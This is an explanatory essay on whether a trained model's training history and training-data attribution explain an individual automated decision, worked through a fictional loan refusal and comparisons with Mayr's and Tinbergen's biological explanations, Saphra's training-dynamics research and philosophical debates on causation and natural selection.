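# Training history and training-data attribution as explanations of an individual automated decision

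## How a trained model comes to decide about one person

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a computer system reached its result about one person, such as why it turned down their loan application or picked out their benefit claim for investigation. Many of these systems use a trained model, a program that gets its behaviour from records of past cases rather than from rules somebody wrote down. We can look for the reason in what the finished model did with the person's data, or in the model's history, meaning what its builders wanted it to predict and whose records they used. Researchers have mostly looked at the finished model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) observed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that "explanation" in the existing literature usually meant an attempt to convey the internal state or logic of an algorithm.

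The decision subject is the person the decision is about. A model small enough to work through by hand helps show what either kind of answer would give that person.

### A model small enough to read

Mira, a fictional applicant, asks a lender for a loan. The lender has kept records of its past borrowers. Each training record pairs what the lender knew when the borrower applied (the features) with what happened afterwards (the label). *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), an analysis of how models screen people for jobs, credit and jail, compares such a dataset to a spreadsheet. Each row is a past person, one or more columns hold outcomes, and the remaining columns hold facts that might predict those outcomes. People choose which rows and columns to include.

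Mira's lender uses a single feature, type of job. Each past borrower is labeled 1 if they repaid and 0 if they defaulted. Of the ten past borrowers with Mira's type of job, five repaid and five defaulted.

The model is a table with one numerical score for each type of job. These scores are its parameters, the values that training adjusts. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, likewise defines training data as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters".

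To fit anything, the training program needs a measure of how wrong the current numbers are. This is the objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Suppose the lender chooses the average squared error. For Mira's type of job, with score $s$ and labels $y_1,\dots,y_{10}$, that is

$$L(s)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(y_i-s)^2=\tfrac12(1-s)^2+\tfrac12 s^2 .$$

A score of 0.6 gives an error of 0.26. A score of 0.5 gives 0.25, which is the lowest possible error because the average of the labels always minimises squared error. This score follows from the objective and the ten records, so nobody had to write an instruction to take an average.

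A training run is the process that produces a model's final parameters. Simple algebra would be enough to find the values in Mira's table, but large models start from initial values and improve them in steps. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes how each step computes new parameters from the old ones, the error on a batch of records, and a learning rate that governs how far the parameters move. If the score for Mira's type of job started at 0.9 and each step closed half the remaining gap to 0.50, it would pass through 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525. The lender lets the run finish, and the score in the table is then 0.50.

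The lender turns a score into a decision by applying a cut-off, which is chosen separately from the model. It approves only scores above 0.55, so it refuses Mira. If it had stopped that run after two steps, she would have scored 0.6 and got the loan. *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) reports a neural network that estimates the probability of default, with a cut-off of 0.5545 instead of the usual 0.5. That figure came from cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-back parts of the data. Anyone whose estimate fell between 0.5 and 0.5545 would get a different decision depending on which cut-off was used with the same network.

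### What changes at full size

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes prediction in general as close to what Mira's lender does. In its account, the training program groups past people by their characteristics, and the prediction for a new person is roughly the average outcome of that person's group. Real models are far more complex, and their groups are rarely so easy to see.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, which the digital bank Nubank uses to predict whether customers would default if the bank raised their credit limits. Its main part is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, which reads a customer's transactions in order. The model is used in credit decisions for more than 100 million people, and the bank rescores all its customers every day.

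| | Mira's lender | Nubank |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | ten for her type of job | 203 million rows, several of which may come from one customer |
| Features | type of job | 291 tabular features, plus the customer's transactions |
| Label | repaid (1) or defaulted (0) | 65 days late on a payment six months on (1), or not (0) |
| Parameters | one score for each type of job | about 330 million in the transformer alone |
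| Objective | average squared error | error in predicting the next piece of a transaction history, then error in predicting the label |

The last row has a complication that Mira's table lacks, because Nubank's engineers train the transformer twice, on two objectives. First they have it predict the next piece of customers' transaction histories. Then they freeze those parameters and fit a much smaller set of added ones to the late-payment label, together with a second network for the tabular features. Most of the transformer's parameters therefore come from a task that doesn't use default as the label, so "the model learned to predict default" describes only part of its training.

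Other lenders work at a similar scale. *CADENCE* (2026) mentions PRAGMA, a family of banking models with up to 1 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 24 billion events from 26 million users before adapting it to credit scoring and other tasks. Upstart, an American lending company, reports more than 100 million repayment events in its training data (*2025 Annual Report*). Nobody can read that many parameters the way one reads Mira's table, and no score is based on a list of just ten borrowers. Many explanations of such models, at any level, are approximations.

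### Two answers to the same question

Mira asks the lender, "Why did you refuse me?" It could reply:

> You told us your type of job. The model's score for that type of job is 0.50, and we approve only scores above 0.55.

Or it could reply:

> We chose to predict whether borrowers repay, and we fitted the model to records of our past borrowers. Ten of them had your type of job, and five of those defaulted.

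The lender could truthfully give both replies. The first is a mechanism-level explanation, which describes how the finished model turned this person's data into this output. The second is a design-level explanation, which describes how the model came to have its dispositions, citing its objective, training data or training run. A disposition is a model's standing tendency to give certain outputs for certain inputs. The model Mira's lender uses is disposed to return 0.50 for anybody in her type of job. It had this disposition before she applied and would have had it even if she had never applied.

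The split follows the distinction *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* draws between two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The "screener" takes one person's characteristics and returns a prediction. The "trainer" produces the screener, using human choices about which past cases to assemble, which outcome to predict and which predictors to allow. A mechanism-level explanation describes how the screener works, and a design-level explanation describes the trainer and what went into it.

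Wachter and colleagues favour counterfactual explanations, such as telling a refused applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. They present these as an alternative to describing a model's internal logic, but under the definitions here a counterfactual is still a mechanism-level explanation, because it holds the finished model fixed and varies only the person's data. The mechanism-level account of Mira's refusal also includes the fact that her score fell below the 0.55 cut-off, but the reason the lender chose 0.55 lies in its lending policy, not in the model's training. Some models keep their training records and use them again for every applicant. Those records are part of both the mechanism and the history, so the two accounts overlap.

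*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) contains the closest published idea to the design-level explanation. It contrasts a mechanistic explanation of an algorithm with a "design explanation", which gives the algorithm's goal, the measurable quantity the designers used to represent that goal, and the tests and data that show how well the algorithm performs. This explains an algorithm by its purpose, just as we might say a chair has a flat seat because somebody meant people to sit on it. A design explanation is narrower than a design-level explanation in one respect, since it leaves out the influence of particular training records. It is also meant for a public that wants to judge the system from an impartial standpoint, whereas Mira is asking about herself. Much of the dispute over design-level explanation is about whether an answer that suits the public also answers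 her question.

Others have drawn similar distinctions. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that understanding why a model has the rules it does requires looking at how it was developed as well as at the model itself. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) distinguishes "model-centric" explanation methods, such as scores for how much each feature mattered, from "data-centric" methods, which look for patterns in the training data.

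### What a design-level explanation can cite

An explanation based on training history can cite the model's objective, including the label that defines what the model predicts. Mira's lender predicts repayment, and it labels a borrower who repaid almost everything 0, the same as one who repaid nothing. A lender that predicted profit per customer from the same ten people's data might have ranked her differently. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* makes the same point with police recruitment. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community, so a model that predicts arrests will rank applicants differently from one that predicts rapport.

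An explanation can also cite the training data as a whole, including who is in it, in what proportions, and who is missing. Mira's lender knows the outcomes only of people it lent to, so the applicants it refused contribute no labels. Upstart addressed this gap by matching its past applicants to similar loans they took out elsewhere. The company reports an accuracy gain more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won. This suggests how much the missing people had mattered, though the figure comes from a letter to shareholders.

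An explanation can instead cite particular training records. A record's influence is the change in an output that would follow from removing or reweighting it, and methods that estimate this are called training-data attribution. Removing any one of the five defaulters would move Mira's score past the cut-off, so each could be cited in her explanation. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that influence can also belong to a set of records, up to the entire training set, and that related records often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. An explanation that cites records can therefore expand gradually into one that cites the data as a whole. A record's influence is also specific to a given training run because, as they note, it depends on the rest of the training set, the model's architecture and even the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of the run.

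### What the person may want an explanation for

Mira could have any of several reasons for asking:

- She may want to understand what happened, with no further plan.
- She may want to correct an error, such as a wrong entry for her own job or a past borrower whom the lender recorded as a defaulter by mistake.
- She may want to change the outcome, by learning what would get her approved next time.
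- She may want to contest the rule, by arguing that type of job should not count or that ten borrowers are too few to judge by.
- She may want to judge whether the lender wronged her, whatever she then does about it.

Wachter and colleagues name three aims for explanations to decision subjects: understanding a decision, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change for a better result. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate the last two more sharply. Recourse is about a future decision, and the person seeking it assumes that the model is sound. Contestability is about a past decision that the person suspects is mistaken, and it requires information good enough to support a demand that the decision-maker revoke or review it. Facts that serve one purpose tend to be useless for the other. A person can act on advice about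 savings but can't act on the fact that a younger applicant would have succeeded, though that fact may be just what they need for a complaint. Huang and Grote treat whether anyone should use the model at all as a third question, justification, which concerns everyone the model might be used to judge. Mira's objection to the rule is partly about justification.

*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 24 lay people about either a system that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment or a health wristband for elderly care. Participants could question the interviewer before deciding whether the system should be used. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. Questions about data came up 43 times, but mostly after the interviewer had handed over a ready-made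 list of questions. No participant was asking about their own refusal, so the study is only indirect evidence of what Mira would want to know. One job-seeker, reading a question about the data on which the system was trained, did not understand the word "trained" and took the data to be "just an input", so a design-level answer may first have to explain basic terms.

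## Proximate and ultimate causes in biology, and how far they fit a trained model

Like Mira's lender, biologists can often give more than one true answer to a "why" question, and they have argued for decades about how to classify them. Their best-known distinction, between proximate and ultimate causes, only partly matches the one between mechanism-level and design-level explanations.

### Mayr's warbler

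Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, set out the distinction in a lecture that he published in *Science*. Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes, which he thought equally legitimate:

- Warblers eat insects, so the bird would have starved in a New Hampshire winter.
- The evolution of its species had given it a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain stimuli by migrating. A screech owl nesting right next to it lacked this constitution and stayed.
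- Its body responds to shortening days, and it was ready to leave once daylight fell below a certain level.
- A cold air mass with northerly winds passed over that day, and the drop in temperature set the bird off.

Mayr called the day length, the cold and the physiology that responds to them the proximate causes of the migration. A proximate cause acts within the organism's lifetime. He called the winter food shortage and the genetic constitution the ultimate causes, because natural selection had built them into the species over many thousands of generations. An ultimate cause is the evolutionary history or function that explains why the organism has the trait.

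He thought that many heated disputes came from people answering different questions. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. An experimenter then showed that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes its legs grow, although it can't yet live on land. The experiment identified a proximate cause but did not refute the evolutionary explanation.

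Only the weather explains why the warbler left on that particular night, since its genetic constitution and the prospect of a food shortage had been present all summer. Mira's application corresponds to the weather, and it reached a model already disposed to return 0.50.

Mayr might have refused to apply the distinction to a trained model, which is inanimate. In an interview on Web of Stories, he called the presence of both kinds of cause an absolute difference between organisms and inanimate matter, which in his view has only one. But his 1961 article compares an animal's purposeful behaviour to that of a programmed computer. His ultimate causes are also distinctive because they "have a history" that is now part of the system, and the same is true of a model's parameters.

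### Tinbergen's four questions

Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided biological explanation more finely, into four questions. Taborsky, in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, recounts that Tinbergen took three problems attributed to Julian Huxley (causation, survival value and evolution) and added the development of the individual. Biologists now usually call the four questions mechanism, function, evolutionary history and development.

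Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, applies the four questions to fever. A full account describes the mechanisms that detect the relevant cues and raise body temperature, how those mechanisms develop in an individual, the selective advantage of being able to run a fever, and how the mechanisms evolved. Nesse classes mechanism and development as proximate, and function and evolutionary history as evolutionary, the term he prefers to "ultimate". Brown (2020), in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, also counts the causes of development within an individual as proximate.

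Tinbergen didn't claim that his four questions were cleanly separate. Taborsky quotes him calling the scheme "pragmatic rather than logical", and points out that survival value helps drive evolution. Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen* describes a 2021 revision by Bergman and Beehner that arranges mechanism, development and evolution by time scale, from the instant to the lifetime to evolutionary time, and treats function as a consequence.

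### What the critics object to

Much of the trouble comes from the word "ultimate". Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that biologists use "proximate" and "ultimate" for two distinctions at once, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between explanations of mechanism and of adaptive function. Mayr himself had warned that "why?" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", and said that the evolutionist means "how come?". Haig recommends dropping "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* lists more readings of Mayr, including one on which he was only separating scientific disciplines.

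Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, welcomed Haig's advice and added that functions are not causes. A bird migrates to get better access to food, but food it has yet to reach can't make it leave. It leaves because of a disposition that past selection produced. They also noted that two commentaries defending ultimate causation disagreed about whether it includes traits that spread through genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common a gene is. Laland and colleagues preferred Tinbergen's questions because these separate function from history.

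Another objection is about the direction of causes. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, pointed out that migration suits Mayr's scheme unusually well because a migrating bird does not affect the seasons. A peacock's tail is harder to fit because it evolved through peahens' preference for such tails, and that preference evolved along with the tail. A peahen's choice of mate is a proximate event in her own life and also a source of selection on males. Earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil then shapes their evolution. In such cases, what happens during an animal's life belongs in both the proximate and the evolutionary explanation.

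Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, replied that their opponents rely on the distinction while attacking it. Laland and colleagues accepted that biologists can describe the peacock in Mayr's terms, but objected that Mayr put development on the proximate side and then treated it as irrelevant to evolution.

Mira's lender is in much the same position as the earthworm. It refuses everyone with her type of job, so nobody with that job adds a new repayment record. Its next model is therefore trained on the same ten borrowers and gives the same 0.50. Today's score is part of both the mechanism that refused Mira and the next model's history. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) point out more generally in *Machine behaviour* that an algorithm may change its own environment, which makes its behaviour much harder to anticipate.

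### The four questions asked of a model

Rahwan and colleagues borrowed Tinbergen's questions to organise the study of machines. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a short outline of the same field, does so "despite fundamental differences" between machines and organisms. Applied to the model that refused Mira, the questions come out like this:

| Question | Fever | Mira's refusal | Nesse's class |
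|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | how the body detects cues and raises its temperature | the table returns 0.50, which is below the cut-off of 0.55 | proximate |
| Development | how the mechanism forms in one individual | a training run on ten records brings the score to 0.50 | proximate |
| Function | what advantage fever gives | a low error in predicting repayment | evolutionary |
| Evolutionary history | how the mechanism arose in ancestors | the lender's earlier models and datasets | evolutionary |

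Training belongs in the development row because it happens to one model and forms that model's dispositions from the data it encounters. The contrast between two birds in Mayr's article makes this clearer. A young cowbird grows up in another species' nest and has never seen another cowbird, yet it seeks them out as soon as it is independent. A newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. Evolution gave the goose only the capacity to become attached, and its early life determines what it becomes attached to.

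A trained model is more like the goose. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, observe that networks with random starting values can do some useful computation but have to learn most of what they can do. The lender's training program lets the table fit whatever records it is given, and the ten borrowers determine the score. The paper also describes an attempt to separate the two contributions. Image classifiers rely more on an object's texture than on its shape, and later work explored how this bias may come from the training data rather than the network's architecture.

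The objective fits the function row better. He and colleagues give the example of a language model solving a simple cipher. Researchers could search its network for an abstract decoding circuit, but they do better to let the training task, predicting the next word, guide their search. They would then expect to find a mechanism that selects answers that were probable in the training text.

Still, a training objective differs somewhat from a biological function. A trait's function is tied to survival, and a lending model presumably stays in use because it makes the lender a profit, which the training error may not reflect at all. The Max Planck outline ties function to the consequences that make particular machines more or less common, which is closer to profit than to training error.

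The objective is both the model's purpose and, unlike a biological function, a direct cause in its development. The error on the current scores drives every step of the run, and it moved Mira's score from 0.9 to 0.7 and onwards. The lower error of the finished table comes too late to set its scores, just as the food at the end of a migration comes too late to start it.

For evolutionary history, He and colleagues name the incentives and market forces that shaped the dominant models. These explain why lenders use such models at all. The line of earlier models and datasets can explain why the lender still has only ten borrowers with Mira's type of job, which is a narrower question and closer to her case.

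"Design-level" and "ultimate" therefore mean different things. An answer that cites the training run, or the particular defaulters who pulled the score down, is about development, which biologists count as proximate, while one that cites repayment as the target is about function, which they count as ultimate. "Training history" covers both, but *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) separates them using Aristotle's four causes. It treats the optimisation process that produced a network as the efficient cause, which brings a thing about, and the task the network solves as the final cause, or purpose.

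A lender that tells Mira "the model learned this from our data" has therefore told her how the score came about, but not what it is for. She needs to know that purpose if she wants to contest the choice of repayment as the target.

### Saphra's case for looking at training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues that researchers cannot understand a finished model without knowing its history. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, begins with cuckoos. For centuries Europeans believed that a cuckoo's egg honoured the nesting bird, which fed its guest more eagerly than its own chicks. She writes that without knowing how the cuckoo's role evolved, it would have been hard to see the nesting bird as a dupe rather than a gracious host.

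Saphra's title refers to methods that examine only the final state of a model. She describes several kinds of structure that a researcher using these methods could mistake for a crucial part of how the network works. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because they did something early in training and no longer do. Others may be side effects that never mattered to the output, which she compares to junk DNA. Still others may make sense only as successors to earlier structures, just as a complex eye could evolve only after light sensing.

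She had to guard against this in her own research. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into distinct clusters that handled new cases differently. The team suspected that some runs had become trapped in one region of possible parameters, where further small improvements would not lead them to the other region. But the runs in the worse cluster might only have been slower, and would have reached the better one with more training. The team could not distinguish these explanations from the final models alone, so they looked at checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Models at the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supported the first explanation, although some models did cross to the better cluster.

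Saphra recognizes that watching a model train is not enough to establish causes. "Causal claims require interventions!" she writes, giving the example of biologists who deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to appear. She also grants that the finished model alone can support simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a particular property.

*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, a later post by Saphra, reports an intervention of this kind. Some language models contain components that specialise in one grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object. Other researchers had found that removing these components from a finished model did more damage than removing other components. But across 25 independently trained models, Saphra and her co-authors found no significant correlation between how strongly a model had this structure and how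 well it handled grammar.

The structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Changing the training to encourage the structure made both happen earlier. Suppressing the structure prevented the jump, and the model's grammar stayed poor. These interventions are much stronger evidence of a causal link than the timing alone, since a third factor could have produced both changes.

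By 2025 Saphra was describing the difference as one between "how" and "why". In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she says that most researchers try to find out how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Her example is image classifiers in which single neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, even though they look essential. Saphra is also wary of experiments on finished models. Switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French only because the neuron interacts with many other parts of the network.

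In Tinbergen's terms, Saphra's argument is about development, although she usually compares training to evolution. The label matters little because her argument depends only on the system's history having left traces in its present state.

How much this matters to someone like Mira depends on the model. A table with one score per type of job cannot contain vestigial structures, but Nubank's network could well have some, because its engineers first trained most of it to predict transactions and then adapted it to predict late payment. If a mechanism-level explanation of a credit refusal picked out a feature inside such a network, Saphra's work would be a reason to check that the feature affects the decision. Her experiments concern language and image models, though, and none tests an explanation given to a person.

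### Outputs that the objective does not explain

A model built to predict repayment may do some things that don't help it predict repayment. Evolutionary biologists are familiar with the mistake of assuming otherwise. Laland and colleagues, in their 2013 reply, recall Gould and Lewontin's 1979 warning that a feature can look designed without being an adaptation. Biologists call such a by-product a spandrel, and Saphra mentions human chins and musicality as proposed examples. Laland and colleagues also quote a 2009 review which found it difficult to make a strong case for adaptation even with functional data and signs of selection in the DNA.

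Even a very simple model at Mira's lender can produce outputs of this kind. Suppose no past borrower had a certain type of job. The training error then contains no term for that job's score, so training leaves the score at its starting value. If that value was 0.9, the lender approves everyone with that job. The lender might say that its model predicts repayment, which is true of the model in general but doesn't explain these approvals.

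By-products can also arise when different people share a parameter. Suppose the lender merges Mira's type of job with a larger one, in which 27 of 30 borrowers repaid. The best shared score is 32 out of 40, or 0.8, and Mira gets her loan. That score fits her own type of job poorly, with an average squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a score of 0.50. The shared score is 0.8 because that suits the other 30 borrowers. In a network with hundreds of millions of shared parameters, such by-products are probably common and much harder to spot.

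The lender can check for some of this by training again from a different starting point. A completed run would bring Mira's original score to 0.50 from any starting point, so the objective and the ten records explain it. The score for the job without borrowers would change with the starting value. Large networks often fall between these cases, and Saphra told Quanta that small events early in training can send a model in a direction from which it can't recover. An explanation that cites the objective therefore needs some evidence that training on that objective tends to produce this output, rather than having produced it once by chance.

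### Where the comparison breaks down

Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, which changes the make-up of later generations. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, changes a single model. This is another reason to class training as development. Training is also more directly connected to the individual than selection is, which matters because the philosophers Elliott Sober and Karen Neander disagreed over whether selection explains an individual's traits at all. Developers do select in places, for instance when they train several versions and keep the best, or test several cut-offs on held-back data, but they are choosing among a few candidates that training has already shaped.

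The time scales also differ, which makes training easier to study than evolution. Evolution took many thousands of generations to produce the warbler's migration, and nobody can run it again. Training a large model may take months, and a developer with the data and computing power can repeat it with one thing changed. Saphra's post illustrates this with the prinia, an African bird whose egg markings differ from one female to the next. Biologists think the markings help it recognise the eggs of a parasitic finch. To test the general idea, they had to rely on birds that had spread to islands without parasites and lost their markings over generations. Saphra's team was able to suppress the grammatical structure and train the model again.

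Outsiders seldom get that chance. Saphra says that companies rarely give researchers checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. A lender might be able to check its model's entire training history even though Mira has no access to it.

The largest difference between trained models and organisms is that models have designers. Mayr insisted that natural selection has no purpose, and that organisms become well adapted without anyone planning it. When biologists say what a fever is for, they are summarizing a history of survival and reproduction. Mira's score has a purpose in the literal sense, because people at the lender chose to predict repayment. They could have chosen something else, and she can ask them to defend their choice.

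The lender's staff did not intend everything the model does. Nobody there decided that people with Mira's type of job should score 0.50, and the staff may not have known that the model gave them that score. But somebody decided to use a model whose training data included only ten borrowers with her type of job, and Mira can ask that person why ten seemed enough.

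## Whether training explains the decision or only the model's dispositions

The lender could accept the full account of how Mira's score came to be 0.50 and still deny that it explains her refusal. Training had ended before she applied, and the program would have refused her in the same way if somebody had typed 0.50 into the table by hand. On this view, training explains the model's dispositions, and only her application and the finished model explain the decision.

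### The screening-off argument

One fact screens off another from an outcome if, once the first is known, learning the second leaves the chances of the outcome unchanged. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $x$ for Mira's application, $h$ for the training history and $y$ for the output. A finished model computes $y$ from $\theta$ and $x$, so

$$P(y\mid\theta,x,h)=P(y\mid\theta,x).$$

From this the lender can argue as follows:

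1. The parameters and the input fix the output.
2. Once these are given, the training history makes no difference to the output.
3. What makes no difference to an output does not explain it.
4. So the training history does not explain the output.

The claim that parameters and input fix the output is hard to dispute. Some models also draw random numbers when they run, and some keep their training records, but we can include both with the parameters and input. To get from the output to the decision, we also need the cut-off. Buijsman describes the same structure in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. A change to the dataset alters the learned function only through the optimisation procedure, and a change to the input affects the output only through that function.

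The trouble starts with the word "given". If we hold Mira's score at 0.50, it makes no difference whether the run started at 0.9 or at 0.1, or which five of the ten borrowers defaulted. But the score is the very thing that training produces. Write $T(h)$ for the parameters that a history produces and $f$ for the model's computation, and the output is

$$y=f(T(h),x),$$

which depends on $h$. If six of the ten borrowers had repaid, the score would have been 0.60 and Mira would have her loan. History makes no difference over and above the parameters, but it makes plenty of difference through them.

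The lender therefore needs a strict reading of the premise that what makes no difference does not explain. The premise draws on a respectable idea, that a cause makes a difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* traces to David Lewis. But the lender has to add that the difference must survive when we hold every intermediate step fixed, and that rules out far too much. Mira's score and the cut-off screen off her type of job, because given a score of 0.50 and a cut-off of 0.55, the lender refuses her whatever her job is. By the same reasoning, nothing Mira wrote on her form explains the refusal, so the strict reading rules out the mechanism-level explanation as well as the design-level one.

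The natural reply is that distant causes explain through nearer ones. Lewis's postscripts to *Causation* discuss a sound system that howls because the sound in the air sustains the signal in the wires, which sustains the sound. Each part of the howl after the first is caused by an earlier part, and the latest part does not cancel what the others contributed.

Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, gives a separate reason to distrust the premise. He imagines failing to get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Fixing either problem alone would not have got him there, so neither makes a difference by itself, yet any decent explanation mentions both. The same would be true of Mira's score and her address if her lender also refused everybody at that address.

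Mira's question may include why the model has these parameters, or that may be a separate question. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes the question of why a decision subject got a certain prediction, asked without qualification, to concern in principle the entire history that led to it. Buijsman likewise thinks we can ask why a system approximates one function rather than another. In his example, face recognition was far less accurate for people with darker skin because the training data contained mostly light-skinned faces, and adding more faces with darker skin narrowed the gap. He denies that this dependence is strictly causal, since he regards a machine-learning system as a mathematical object, but he holds that dependence is enough for explanation.

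The face-recognition case does not entirely rule out the lender's position, though. The composition of the training data explains a lasting feature of the system, its gap in accuracy between groups, but not obviously why the system got one particular face wrong.

### What sets off a refusal, and what arranged for it

The philosopher Fred Dretske asked a similar question about minds. If nerve signals make a person's limbs move, what is left for the person's reasons to explain? He distinguished two kinds of cause, which *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* illustrates with a computer. When someone moves the mouse and the cursor moves, the mouse's movement is the triggering cause. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect.

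Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe a case of Dretske's that is closer to a trained model. A rat sits in a box with a light and a lever. At first, some internal state of the rat registers that the light is on but does not make it press the lever. The rat gets a reward only when it presses the lever while the light is on, and eventually it happens to do so. After enough rewarded presses, the internal state causes the rat to press. A triggering explanation of one of these later presses starts with the light and follows the signals from the eye to the paw. A structuring explanation gives the training, which is why that state leads to pressing rather than to some other movement.

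Mira's application corresponds to the light, because it triggered the refusal. Training is the reason an application with her type of job would get a score of 0.50, and the lender's choice of cut-off is the reason such a score would lead to a refusal. Training is therefore only one of at least two structuring causes.

A structuring cause need not be a good reason. Lockery and Stich imagine a friend whose thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. He may have wired it that way to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke, and if it was a joke, that is the explanation. Similarly, ten records may be a poor basis for a lending decision and still be why the model gives the score it does.

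Dretske defines behaviour as a process in which an internal state causes a movement, and the movement is only the end of that process. His answer to whether a structuring cause explains the behaviour itself or only its background depends on this definition. When Mira asks "Why did you refuse me?", she can plausibly be asking about the refusal as an event on a certain day, in which case her application is the obvious thing to cite, or about why that application led to a refusal, which the structuring causes explain directly.

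According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many of Dretske's critics objected that he had explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, when they wanted an explanation of each single case. The same objection could be made about Mira, that training explains why applications like hers are refused but not why hers was. This objection seems weak for a model like her lender's. The table treats every application with her type of job the same way, and there is no further link between her application and her score to explain. Training does not explain why such an application arrived at all. A more serious objection is that training does not distinguish her from the applicants who succeeded, since they all share one training history.

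### Sam's reading and the lender's best model

Elliott Sober's doubt about what natural selection explains raises a different problem. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Sam learned elsewhere and would be able to read even if the school had turned him away. Sober thought natural selection similarly explains why a population consists of organisms with a certain trait, but not why any one of them has the trait rather than lacking it.

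Helgeson (2015) notes in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* that Sober built partly on work by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin contrasted two ways of explaining why a group is as it is. A developmental explanation describes how the members themselves changed. For example, a class can read because each child in it learned to. A variational explanation treats the members as unchanged and explains why those members are present. Lewontin read Darwin's theory as variational.

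Karen Neander replied that this treats selection as a sieve, when in nature it is cumulative. The organisms that survive one round produce the next generation, in which new mutations arise. Selection for the first steps towards an eye therefore makes the later steps more likely, and so helps to explain why a particular animal has an eye.

Sober answered in 1995 with an example that Birch quotes. His sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream. Selection might likewise explain why an animal exists without explaining why it has one trait rather than another. The argument assumes that the animal could not have had different parents, so if selection had gone differently, it would either have had the same traits or never have existed. Helgeson points out that Neander's side also needs an account of identity, because it must explain why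 the eyeless animal in its imagined history would be the same animal as the actual one.

Birch attacks the test that Sober relies on. Suppose a dark moth's parents carried the gene for dark colouring, in a place where pale moths always die before breeding. If the parents had carried the pale gene, they would have died young and this moth would not exist. So it is false that the moth would have been pale, and the test implies, absurdly, that the parents' genes are irrelevant to its colour. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, calls Birch's kind of objection the most promising of the three he reviews but argues that it also fails.

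Lenders select models much as the classroom admits children, although none of these philosophers was writing about trained models. Suppose Mira's lender trains five networks with different random seeds, tests them on held-back records and keeps the most accurate, which refuses her. The comparison did not give that network its disposition to refuse her, which it already had and would have had even if the lender had discarded the file. Neander's reply does not apply here because nothing descends from the chosen network, but it would start to apply if the lender used that network as the starting point for another round of training.

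Sober's objection therefore applies to picking the best model as an explanation of what the model is like. But Mira asked why she was refused. She dealt with whichever network the lender had put in place, so if one of the other four would have approved her, the lender's choice helps explain the refusal. In a similar example from Witteveen, Rose's preference for blue-eyed partners helps explain why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them. The lender's choice is part of the model's history, and it helps explain the decision without explaining the disposition, which is the reverse of what the lender claimed at the start.

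Gradient descent is much more like teaching Sam to read. The lender's training run adjusted the same table throughout, and if one more of the ten borrowers had repaid, that table would have ended up at 0.60 instead of 0.50. Helgeson observes that nobody worries about identity when a runner says he might have finished a half-marathon if he had trained harder, because the runner who finishes and the runner who gives up share a past. The two possible tables also share a past. Evolution provides no comparable shared past, because generations of other animals come between the change in selection and the animal in question.

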